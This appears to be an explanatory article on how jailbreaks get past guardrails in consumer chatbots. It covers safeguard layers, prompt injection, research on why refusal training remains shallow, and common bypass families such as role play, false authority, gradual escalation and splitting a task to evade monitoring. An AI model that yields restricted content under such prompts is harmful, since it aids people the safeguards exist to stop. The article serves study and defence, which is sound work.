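# Guardrail bypass in consumer chatbots: why the model is the target, and how bypasses are studied and mitigated

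## What guardrails in a chat product are, and why attackers target the model

Consumer chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer most requests and decline the rest. A guardrail is any measure that keeps such a product from giving restricted content, which is output the provider's rules forbid, such as help with weapons or malware, or sexual images of real people. Providers train some guardrails into the language model, the program that writes the replies, and place others around it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its guardrails, and a bypass is one successful use of a jailbreak. An attacker doesn't need to break into a computer, because jailbreaks can be typed into the same chat box that every user has.

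The term "jailbreaking" originally meant getting around Apple's restrictions to put your own apps on an iPhone. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, hobbyists began using it for chatbots too. *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) described these hobbyists the following April. Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student, ran a website called Jailbreak Chat, where visitors posted prompts and voted on how well they worked. Anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors were trying similar things, and Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society placed them all in a tradition that goes back at least to the phone hackers of the 1950s. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company encourages people to push the limits of its models, but also that it warns, suspends or bans users who keep sending prompts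 that violate its policies.

### The path of a message

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. The request may pass through six stages. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring as separate layers in a post about the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5. Chat products usually have a system prompt as well, and a classifier can check either the message or the reply, which makes six. Providers differ in the details, but the usual order is as follows.

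The first check is on the account, when the provider knows something about the person (an email address, perhaps a payment card, any past trouble) but nothing yet about the request. The provider can turn away people it has banned and can give different people different versions of a model, as Anthropic does. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards and is available only to selected members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partner programme. But a ransomware author with a new account and a clean record can still easily get into the ordinary product.

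The product then puts a system prompt in front of the user's message. This is a block of instructions from the provider that the user normally does not see. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* explains that companies use it to set the tone of replies and to steer the model away from toxic or embarrassing ones. It can also contain outright prohibitions. The programmer Simon Willison, who annotated the system prompt of the older model Claude 4, quotes a passage that prohibits Claude from giving information that could help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and from writing malicious code, including ransomware. But a system prompt cannot block anything, because it is only text and works only as far as the model follows it.

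Before the model replies, an input classifier may score the message. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that estimates whether a text is in a forbidden category. The score depends only on the request and any earlier conversation. A plain request for ransomware is easy to classify. When the safeguards on Fable 5 block a request, the product can send the query to another model, Opus 4.8, and notify the user of the switch. Forrester reports that, according to Anthropic, this happens in under 5% of sessions and the conservative tuning will sometimes block harmless requests, which are called false positives.

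If the message gets this far, the model receives it in one long text with the system prompt and the earlier conversation, and continues that text piece by piece. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline forbidden requests, has made "I can't help with that" a likely continuation here. The model has access to more of the conversation than any other stage, and it is the only stage that could write the ransomware.

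An output classifier checks the model's reply and can cut it off. It can catch harm that the input classifier misses, since an innocent-looking message can lead to a reply that is plainly working malware. It does less well when each reply is harmless alone but the replies are harmful in combination.

Offline monitoring comes last and examines conversations that have already taken place. It cannot stop a reply, but it covers many conversations, so a provider can notice a pattern and act against the account.

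None of the six stages has reliable information about why the person is asking. The person's purpose hardly matters for ransomware, since almost nobody has a good reason to request it, but for much other content it matters more than anything in the message.

### What providers restrict

Harmful help is the restricted content most people have in mind: instructions, plans or code that someone could use to hurt others. Anthropic's post on Fable 5 has an unusually detailed list for cybersecurity, where nearly every skill is dual use (useful for both harmless and harmful ends). One of its four classes, "prohibited use", covers ransomware and other malware, moving stolen data off its owner's devices, and digital sabotage of power or water systems. Anthropic says it groups these together because attackers gain far more from them than defenders do.

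"High-risk dual use" is a harder category to justify forbidding because it includes the daily work of security professionals. Companies hire people to break into their systems and report what they find, and these people develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) just as criminals do. Anthropic writes that the difference is who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A user can make claims about both in a message, but the model can't check them. Anthropic is blocking the whole category for Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

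The next categories down are "low-risk dual use", such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and "benign use", such as debugging or installing security patches. Anthropic expects to allow many low-risk requests but deliberately blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin, so that fewer dangerous requests get through. Taking malware apart to study it counts as benign, so a request to write ransomware and a request to explain how a captured sample works are at opposite ends of the list, even though they share much of their vocabulary.

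Some restrictions change over time. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but accepts it finding the ones they can. Under that rule, the same output may be restricted one month and permitted later, once competitors' models can also produce it.

The provider sets these limits, and they need not match the law or anyone else's idea of danger. In 2023 ChatGPT declined to explain how to pick a lock. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz he needed a jailbreak to get a prediction for a college basketball tournament. A bypass like that breaks a rule but harms no one, so counting bypasses without examining the outputs can overstate the harm.

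Forbidden sexual and violent material can be harmful in itself, whatever the user does with it later. The Claude 4 system prompt that Willison quotes calls for caution with any content about minors that could be used to sexualise, groom or abuse children, explicitly including creative and educational writing. It defines a minor as anyone under 18 anywhere, or anyone older who is classed as a minor in their region. Willison points out that the second part of this definition relies on the model's knowledge of different countries. Sexual images of real people also belong in this category, as does hate speech, which Metz lists among the things that restrictions on early chatbots were meant to prevent.

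A third kind of restricted content is text that already exists inside the product. A model may have memorised parts of its training data, including private records. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), a study for the security firm NCC Group, notes that overtrained models reproduce their training text word for word more often. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, catalogues attacks on AI systems in ATLAS and republishes the entries in a companion catalogue, D3FEND. The D3FEND entry *LLM Data Leakage* also lists databases connected to the model and information from other users as sources of sensitive text.

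The system prompt is the other text of this kind, and opinions differ on whether it needs protecting. MITRE D3FEND's *Extract LLM System Prompt* treats system prompts as valuable intellectual property that can form part of a provider's competitive advantage. 0DIN's *Security Boundaries*, which sets out the flaw categories of a bug-bounty programme for AI models, rates extracting a system prompt as a low-severity flaw and notes that not everyone considers the text confidential. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts, does not regard techniques for revealing them as cybersecurity risks, and does not intend to prevent those techniques.

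Anthropic's position is sound as long as the prompt contains no secrets, a condition that application developers have failed to meet. The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2024) added "System Prompt Leakage" to the 2025 edition of its ten main risks for applications built on language models, because incidents had shown that many developers were wrong to assume their prompts were safely isolated. nccdavid gives the example of a prompt that contains an access key and an instruction never to reveal it. OWASP's next edition, from August 2026, widens the entry to "Hidden Context Exposure" and advises developers to treat nothing in the model's context as secret, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The same edition also notes that knowing a model's hidden rules helps an attacker target their attempts, which is a slight argument against publishing prompts.

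### Why the model is the target

In ordinary computer security, an asset and the control that protects it are separate. A bank, for example, keeps its records in a database behind a login system, and an attacker who cannot get past the login looks for another way to the database. nccdavid observes that a machine-learning model can be an asset, a control, and a potential attacker at once in the same application.

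In a chat product, what the model has learned about malware or poisons lies in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine every reply. The tendency to refuse lies in the same weights. An attacker who wants the restricted ability doesn't need to break into a server, because the model that has the ability also determines, message by message, whether to use it, and anyone with an account can send it messages. 0DIN's *Guardrail Jailbreak*, the entry for this kind of attack, states that "the model itself is the target." The attack happens at inference, the ordinary running of a model to produce replies, and requires no access to other systems, no use of tools and no planted data. The attacker has black-box access, meaning they can send messages and read replies but can't see the weights or the code.

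This position also makes some standard advice less useful. nccdavid recommends that designers treat the model itself as a possible attacker and keep it away from anything an attacker should not have. OWASP's 2026 edition similarly tells developers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's boundary, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. This advice suits a customer-service bot, which can do its job without reading every customer's records. It works less well for a general chatbot that knows how ransomware works, because the provider cannot cut a finished model off from the knowledge in its weights, and the reply itself is the harm. Of the recommended limits, the provider can mainly use checks on replies before they go out and restrictions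 on who gets access to which model.

Attackers can also retry. MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Jailbreak* describes attackers who keep revising a prompt until it succeeds, and D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Crafting* adds that they may go on revising it until it works consistently. Even an unchanged prompt can fail on one attempt and work on another, because chatbots normally produce their replies with some randomness. If a prompt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attempts are not independent, since some prompts will fail however often anyone sends them, and a provider may well suspend an account that sends 300. Still, a failed attempt takes only a few seconds, and the attacker can usually try again.

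Attackers also learn from failed attempts. From a refusal, they learn at least that this wording does not work. They may also learn which stage was responsible, because a refusal in the model's own words looks different from a notice that the product has switched to another model. The Fable 5 notice lets honest users know which model answered them, but attackers can read it too. According to nccdavid, even when an application shows users only one of two fixed responses, an attacker who sends enough queries can gradually reconstruct the hidden instructions, because each response rules out some possibilities. The model's errors make individual results unreliable, but repeating queries largely makes up for this.

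One advantage providers have is that they can change the model. Metz reports that a prompt that works on one system may fail on another, and that one that got lock-picking instructions from ChatGPT's original model worked only occasionally on its successor, GPT-4. Riedl expected "sort of a race", in which updates disable some jailbreaks and people find new ones.

### Prompt injection, theft and open weights

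People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. The victim is usually the user. In one OWASP scenario, a person asks a chatbot to summarise a web page, and hidden text on the page causes the model to leak the private conversation to whoever planted the text. Riedl, a professor, tried a harmless version by adding a line in white text on a white background to a personal web page. Microsoft's Bing chatbot then reported that Riedl was friends with Roko's Basilisk, the evil AI of a well-known thought experiment. Prompt injection can also happen without an attacker. In another OWASP scenario, a company puts an instruction in a job advert to catch applications written by AI, and an applicant unknowingly triggers it by asking a chatbot to polish a CV.

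In a jailbreak, the user and the attacker are the same person. If anyone gets hurt, it is usually someone outside the conversation.

Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection", complains in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) that people confuse the two. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* records both definitions. Prompt injection attacks an application through untrusted text that the application joins to its developer's trusted prompt. It is named after SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside the model. By Willison's test, an attack is prompt injection only if trusted and untrusted text are joined. The test does not sort every case cleanly, because a consumer chatbot joins a system prompt to everything its users type. A user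 who persuades a shop's chatbot to ignore its instructions has therefore committed prompt injection against the shop, even though no hidden text is involved.

Stealing a model's weights is a different kind of attack from bypassing its guardrails. 0DIN rates weight theft "Severe" and a guardrail jailbreak "Low". In its example of theft, the attacker breaks in through a flaw in the infrastructure that runs the model and takes a near-identical copy. The gap between the ratings makes sense because a jailbreak yields only some replies from a model on the provider's machines, where the provider can monitor use and later fix the weakness. A thief keeps the model's full abilities for good and can run it without classifiers, monitoring or the risk of losing an account. Rating every jailbreak "Low" is too simple, though. Anthropic notes that some unblock only minor misbehaviour while others open up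 a wide range of harmful output.

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own hardware without most of the stages that a message passes through in a commercial product. The refusal training remains, but users can retrain the model to refuse less or edit the parts responsible for refusals. MITRE's entry on jailbreaks notes that people share the resulting "uncensored" models in public collections such as Hugging Face, where others can get them without having to find a clever prompt. A provider that keeps its weights private avoids this problem but still faces attackers who use the chat interface.

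### Where the definitions disagree

The standard reference works define jailbreaking in slightly inconsistent ways. 0DIN defines a guardrail jailbreak as a direct attack on the model's safety mechanisms, in which the attacker crafts prompts that make the model ignore, bypass or override its guardrails and produce harmful or restricted content. MITRE ATLAS uses a broader definition that covers inducing the model to produce what its makers want it to withhold, either by prompting it or by modifying its weights or safety mechanisms. Someone who modifies an open model to make it "uncensored" has therefore jailbroken it under MITRE's definition but not under 0DIN's. OWASP's 2025 list calls jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection" in which the attacker's input causes the model to disregard its safety protocols entirely.

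OWASP's classification conflicts with Willison's and with MITRE's, since ATLAS lists prompt injection and jailbreaking as separate techniques. They conflict because OWASP's definition of prompt injection covers any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, which includes almost any jailbreak. According to SC Media, OWASP tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaking in 2023 and then broadened its view, distinguishing more clearly between instructions from the user and instructions that arrive through outside material. 0DIN keeps separate categories, but its entry for prompt injection mentions overriding safety mechanisms and refers readers to MITRE's jailbreak technique. For a consumer chatbot, the narrower usage is more practical because it separates cases in which the user needs protection from those in which the user is the attacker.

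Read strictly, the word "entirely" in OWASP's definition excludes a prompt that gets one forbidden question answered while the model still refuses all the others. Many of the prompts that people call jailbreaks do no more than that. It is also unclear which guardrails have to fail. 0DIN means the model's built-in ones, whereas Anthropic speaks of techniques that bypass a model's "safeguards", a word it also uses for the classifiers outside the model. If a prompt gets past the model's refusal and a classifier then stops the reply, the prompt could count as a jailbreak under 0DIN's wording, but a provider could reasonably say that nothing got out. Companies and researchers do argue about what counts. Shortly after the launch of Fable 5, a hacker announced a prompt-based jailbreak of it, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported Anthropic's reply that it was not a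 real one.

OWASP treats prompt injection and jailbreaking separately when it discusses remedies, even though its own classification groups them together. Developers who build on someone else's model can reduce prompt injection through their system prompts and input handling. OWASP says that preventing jailbreaks effectively requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. For a closed model, only the provider can make those updates.

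## How models learn to refuse, and why the lesson has gaps

A language model does not start out refusing requests. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Some of that text is about writing malware or making poisons, and a model that predicts such text well can also write it. Providers filter the collection, but Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) point out in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* that filtering cannot make a model unlearn what it has learned. Later safety measures suppress the knowledge but do not remove it.

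The rest of training changes which answers the model is likely to give. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers first train the model to imitate good example answers, which for harmful requests are refusals. The model then writes two answers to each prompt, and human raters or another AI model choose the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. If raters choose refusals over working ransomware, refusals score higher and the model gives them more often.

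Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for preferences, raters choose an answer to which the reward model gives score r₁ over one with score r₂ with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means raters choose the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. Developers adjust the reward model until its scores fit the choices raters made.

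### Why a forbidden answer stays possible

A model that chased high scores without limit would drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from the model it was before reinforcement learning. Training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the answers the new model gives, of the logarithm of (new probability ÷ starting probability), and it is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets the price of moving away. For each request, the best possible solution is

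new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this solution π*. Some algebra turns the quantity above into β log Z − β × KL(new model ‖ π*). Training cannot change the first term, and a divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when the new model equals π*.

The exponential of a finite number is always above zero, so any answer the starting model might have given keeps some probability, however badly it scores. This happens because, when an answer's probability is almost zero, raising it slightly reduces the divergence penalty by more than it lowers the expected reward.

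Suppose the starting model gives a forbidden answer to some request 20% of the time and an acceptable one 80% of the time, odds of 1 to 4, and that acceptable answers score 5β higher. Training multiplies the odds of the forbidden answer by exp(−5), or about 0.0067, so its probability falls to about 0.17%, roughly one reply in 600. Reducing it to one in a million would require a score gap of about 12.4β.

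If someone phrases the same request so unusually that the gap the model has learned is only 1β, the multiplier is exp(−1), or about 0.37. The forbidden answer still has a probability of about 8.4%, or about one reply in twelve.

Lowering β makes a gap of 5β easier to reach, but it also magnifies every mistake in the reward model. At β = 0.1, the gap is only half a point, which the reward model can learn from raters who choose the refusal 62% of the time. However, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that the damage from a wrong score grows exponentially with the size of the error divided by β. In the example, a scoring error of 4β in favour of the forbidden answer multiplies its odds by about 55, raising its probability from 0.17% to 8.4%. Such errors are hard to rule out because raters record only which answer is better,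 not by how much, so a reward model can fit their choices perfectly and still get the size of the gaps wrong.

The formula also describes ideal training, which real algorithms don't achieve. Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple compared three common training algorithms with the optimum on a safety task, using an open model with seven billion parameters. One was the method of Rafailov and colleagues, which learns directly from the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. At every level of divergence tested, all three gained substantially less reward than the formula allows. Generating many answers and keeping the best came close to the optimum, but at the high end it needed almost 10,000 answers per request, far too many for a chat product.

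### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The formula does not predict which requests will have a small gap. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes that researchers still use to explain why jailbreaks work.

They called one of them competing objectives. Training rewards a chat model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and being safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. For instance, a user can add a harmless-looking demand about the answer's form that is hard to meet while refusing. Training has penalised the model for turning down harmless demands, so it tends to comply. Once a reply has begun cooperatively, a sudden refusal would be unlike most pretraining text. In the formula, the reward for following instructions now counts in favour of the forbidden answer. If that reward is worth 3β, the gap in the example shrinks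 from 5β to 2β and the probability of the forbidden answer rises from 0.17% to about 3.3%.

The other cause, mismatched generalisation, arises because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may be able to read a request in an obscure notation or a rare language even though it has never seen a refusal of a request in that form. This is the case with the gap of 1β in the worked example, and it is where the example simplifies most. The formula holds for the kinds of request that training covered. For anything else the network extrapolates, and the "learned gap" is shorthand for how much of the refusal training happens to carry over.

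In the spring of 2023, Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on the then-current GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their main set had 32 harmful requests. Half came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and the researchers adapted the rest from Anthropic's red-teaming data (red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent, to find weaknesses before others do). The companies had already worked on these requests. The researchers tried 30 methods, most of them built on the two ideas and a few taken from the website Jailbreak Chat. They labelled almost 3,000 replies by hand as refusals, on-topic answers or unclear. The shares of the 32 requests that got an on-topic answer were as follows.

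| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% | 97% |
| Request in an encoded form | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Best combination of simple methods | 94% | 84% | did not work |
| At least one method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

To check that the combinations were not tuned to those 32 requests, the researchers had GPT-4 write new ones and kept 317 that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked plainly. They did not look at this set until they had collected the data. With the best combination, GPT-4 answered 93% of the requests and Claude answered 89%.

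The most direct evidence for competing objectives is a pair of control tests on GPT-4. One method asked the model to open its reply in a particular way and worked on 22% of requests. Replacing that opening with a neutral greeting reduced the figure to 6%. Another method told the model not to use the usual wording of a refusal and worked on 25% of requests. Reversing those instructions reduced the figure to zero. With 32 requests, successes fell from seven to two and from eight to zero, so the exact percentages mean little, but both differences are in the direction the theory predicts.

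GPT-3.5 Turbo's low score on encoded requests is evidence for mismatched generalisation. The score was low because the model could not decode the requests, not because of its safety training, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 could decode them and answered a third, so its greater capability made it more vulnerable here.

Claude's results also show the limits of patching one method at a time. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role play, and every role-play prompt failed on it. Claude also refused a harmless control request in that format, a false positive. But other methods still got answers to all 32 requests.

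Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not solve the problem. Training itself optimises competing objectives, including a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and each new ability adds to what safety training must cover. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning protections as sophisticated as the model they protect. A simpler filter would miss a harmful request written in an encoding that only the model can read.

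This evidence has two limitations. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success without grading its accuracy, so the 94% figure does not measure how often requests got useful help. They also had only black-box access to the models, so they could confirm their two proposed causes only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and said the specific reasons for many failures were not sufficiently understood. It refines the hypothesis by examining which domains of language each stage of training covers.

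More recent tests suggest that the crude forms of mismatched generalisation have become less of a problem. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju ran 3,312 single-message tests on three models from 2025: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They sorted 13 techniques by the kind of defence each was meant to evade, and scored replies by severity, with partial credit for partial leaks. Techniques that disguised the wording of a request scored only 13%, while those aimed at the checking of replies scored between 72% and 79%. The low figure is a real change from 2023, when simple disguises worked on a sizeable minority of requests, although the two scoring systems differ too much for an exact comparison. It is also unclear how much of the change is due to refusal training, because it's hard to tell from outside a product whether the model refused or a filter blocked the exchange.

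Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 116 attacks and 63 defences. They similarly conclude that, across the field, newer models often resist plain harmful requests better than older ones did, but that this does not imply they resist jailbreaks. Their own experiments used two small open models, so the evidence for large commercial products comes mostly from the work they reviewed.

### Shallow safety training

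In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found a more specific gap by looking at where in a reply safety training has its effect. They noticed that refusals tended to begin the same way. Given 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Meta's Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock phrases, and Google's Gemma-7B began 96.7% with a single phrase.

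The researchers then took the base versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, which had no safety training, and supplied the first words of a refusal. Without those words, base Llama-2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions and base Gemma to 85.4%. With them, the rates fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama-2 and between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the phrase. The base models had learned in pretraining that a text that opens with a refusal normally continues as one. Safety training could therefore get most of its measured benefit just by making those opening words more likely.

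Qi and colleagues compared how safety-trained and base models predicted each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later on. When the safety-trained models were given the opening of a harmful answer, the share of cases in which they continued it harmfully rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. The researchers called this pattern "shallow safety alignment", where alignment means the training that makes a model safe.

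Qi and colleagues attribute the shortcut to gaps in the training data. People who write example answers do not naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored only on answers it has written itself. Once nearly all of its answers to harmful requests open with a refusal, training rarely includes one that starts by helping, so it rarely corrects what the model writes after such a start.

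*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds another reason why safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. Training changes poor predictions most, and after the first words of a refusal the base model already predicts the rest fairly well, so it has little left to learn. By their theorem, if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the learning signal at that position is smaller than a constant times √(2ε). But when they measured two Llama models, the probabilities settled at around 0.5, where √(2ε) equals 1 and the bound no longer rules anything out. Lyu and colleagues accept that their assumption is idealised, but argue that 0.5 is already high for open-ended text, where many wordings mean the same thing. The probabilities did rise sharply after the first few tokens, as their explanation requires.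 *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different explanation for why training mostly changes early tokens, which is that they influence every later prediction and so collect learning signals from all of them.

Lyu and colleagues also found that a model can be led back to a harmful answer after a long stretch of refusal, so depth is only part of the problem.

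It is uncertain how well the 2024 finding describes current products. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still calls the safety training of current models shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues, who tested seven-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024. *SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) reported a counterexample, a method that trains models to reason about safety before they answer. On safety prompts, the divergence from the base model stayed high through the reasoning and the final answer, while on general prompts it stayed low. Shallowness therefore depends on the training method, and developers now have methods meant to avoid it. However, high divergence shows only that training changed the later tokens, so a model with high divergence could still be easy to jailbreak. Nobody outside the companies can measure the divergence for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because doing so requires the token probabilities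 of both the finished model and its base version.

### Refusal inside the network

Researchers have also looked for refusal in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in the open chat models they studied depended largely on one direction, a pattern across these numbers that can be strong or weak.

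Later researchers kept part of this account and corrected the rest. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal in three open models. Some concerned safety, while others concerned requests that lacked information or asked for something the model could not do. Each kind had its own direction, and in the model they mapped in detail, most pairs of directions had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of the 11 had almost the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests, as developers want, but also more harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the reply cited a policy or asked for clarification. These models therefore seem to have a single control over whether they refuse, but many internal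 patterns feed into it.

*Minionese* (2026) summarises two other corrections, both from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal, and that under some jailbreaks the internal sign of harmfulness remains even though the model no longer refuses. Competing objectives would explain this, because the model has detected the problem but something else has outweighed it. If mismatched generalisation were the cause, the sign of harmfulness should also be weak or missing. The two causes that Wei and colleagues inferred from outside the network may therefore leave different traces inside it, but these traces are not yet a reliable way to tell the causes apart.

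### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Since training leaves a forbidden answer with some probability, it is natural to ask whether a suitable prompt can always raise it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that one can, under certain assumptions. They score each sentence on some behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

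P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved source, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad source before any prompt. The theorem assumes that

- α is above zero;
- the bad source behaves badly after every possible prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ;
- the two sources remain distinguishable however long the text gets. As the bad source goes on writing, each new sentence is on average more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by a logarithmic margin of more than d. (Wolf and colleagues write β for this margin, a letter that the training objective already uses.)

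Then for any small ε there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most

(1/d) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which source is producing the text. The odds of the bad source start at α to 1 − α. Each sentence typical of the bad source multiplies those odds by about exp(d), so a few sentences can overcome a very small α. Making the bad source a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/d sentences to the bound, or about one if d is 7.

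From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that ln(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and d is between 5 and 20. This puts the bad source's starting weight between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. Even so, with ε at 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of only one to seven sentences. Their test on Llama 2 13B chat agreed with this, as the model's behaviour turned bad after about three sentences.

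Some familiar precautions raise the cost without changing the result. With a protective system prompt, the required length grows in proportion to the length of that prompt. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good source, and the user has to write more to outweigh them. Generating n answers and releasing the best one adds ln(n)/d sentences, which even for a thousand answers is between about 0.3 and 1.4. (These last three results, apart from the one on best answers, need further assumptions about how similar the two sources are.)

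Safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. Wolf and colleagues conjecture this from their estimate of d, which was about five times smaller in a model without safety training.

The theorem applies only if a source inside the model produces the behaviour dependably, so it doesn't show that any behaviour with non-zero probability can be prompted out of a model, as people sometimes summarise it. A language model gives some minute probability to almost any string of text, including the correct solution to a problem far beyond its abilities, but no one expects three well-chosen sentences to produce that solution reliably. Such a source is plausible for ransomware, given how much malicious code there is in pretraining data, but not for a weapon design that the model could not work out.

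It is not known whether a real chat model resembles such a mixture. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the bad source from Llama 2, so they used a second copy of the model, trained to behave badly, as a stand-in. They tested for agreeableness and opposition to immigration, which can show in a single sentence. Working malware is much longer, and every part has to be correct. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only the next sentence, and that longer outputs would need a different unit of text and different values of α and d.

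The proof also constructs its prompt by sampling from the bad source, which a user of ChatGPT or Claude cannot do. A short jailbreak might therefore exist but be very hard to find, although the tests of 2023 suggest that finding one was fairly easy then. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail. But the bound is a handful of sentences, so such a limit would be of little use in a chat product that accepts whole documents.

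The theorem's biggest limitation for real products is that it covers only a model with fixed weights, without safeguards such as account bans or a classifier that reads the reply. The result on choosing the best of n answers comes closest to covering these, but that procedure always releases one of the answers, whereas a chat product can check the reply and release nothing.

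## How users get past refusals in practice

People write jailbreaks by trial and error, copy them from others or, less often, have a program search for them. The best record of the copying comes from ChatGPT's first year. For *Do Anything Now* (2024), Shen, Chen and colleagues gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They also found 28 accounts whose owners kept refining such prompts for more than 100 days. The paper's title comes from the best-known type, "DAN", which told ChatGPT to play a character with no rules.

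### The main families

DAN belongs to the oldest family of bypasses, which give the model a false context or role. The user presents a forbidden request as part of a story or game, or as a question to an invented character. This can work because criminals in fiction often explain their work, and a model that refused to write any such scene would be of little use to novelists. Defenders can usually recognize these bypasses by the detail requested, such as correct chemical quantities, which a thriller doesn't need to make a chemist sound competent.

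Claims of authority work because the model can't check them. Such a claim is weak evidence of misuse, since honest professionals explain themselves too, but later messages may contradict it. The false story can also end up in the model's output. SecuriTricks' *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (2026) describes attackers who presented requests for exploits as part of security competitions or research. That framing appeared in the passwords and session names the models generated, where defenders of the targeted systems could spot it.

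Persuasion may involve no false claims. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models learn from human text how people respond to flattery or shared identity, and that human raters then reinforce this by rewarding agreeable answers. Such messages look much like ordinary politeness, so filters have difficulty detecting them. The reasoning that some models write before they answer may be a better signal. In a few of the tests, that reasoning described the user as trying to flatter the model.

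In gradual escalation, the user starts with a harmless request and asks for a little more in each message. The model's earlier answers make the next answer a natural continuation. A filter that scores messages one at a time will often miss this, but one that scores the whole conversation can detect the drift towards a forbidden topic.

Other users split a task into harmless-looking parts, request them in separate conversations and assemble the results themselves. This can defeat even a filter that checks the whole conversation, because no single conversation contains the whole task. Offline monitoring usually has to link the requests, which may come from several accounts, for example through recurring targets or files.

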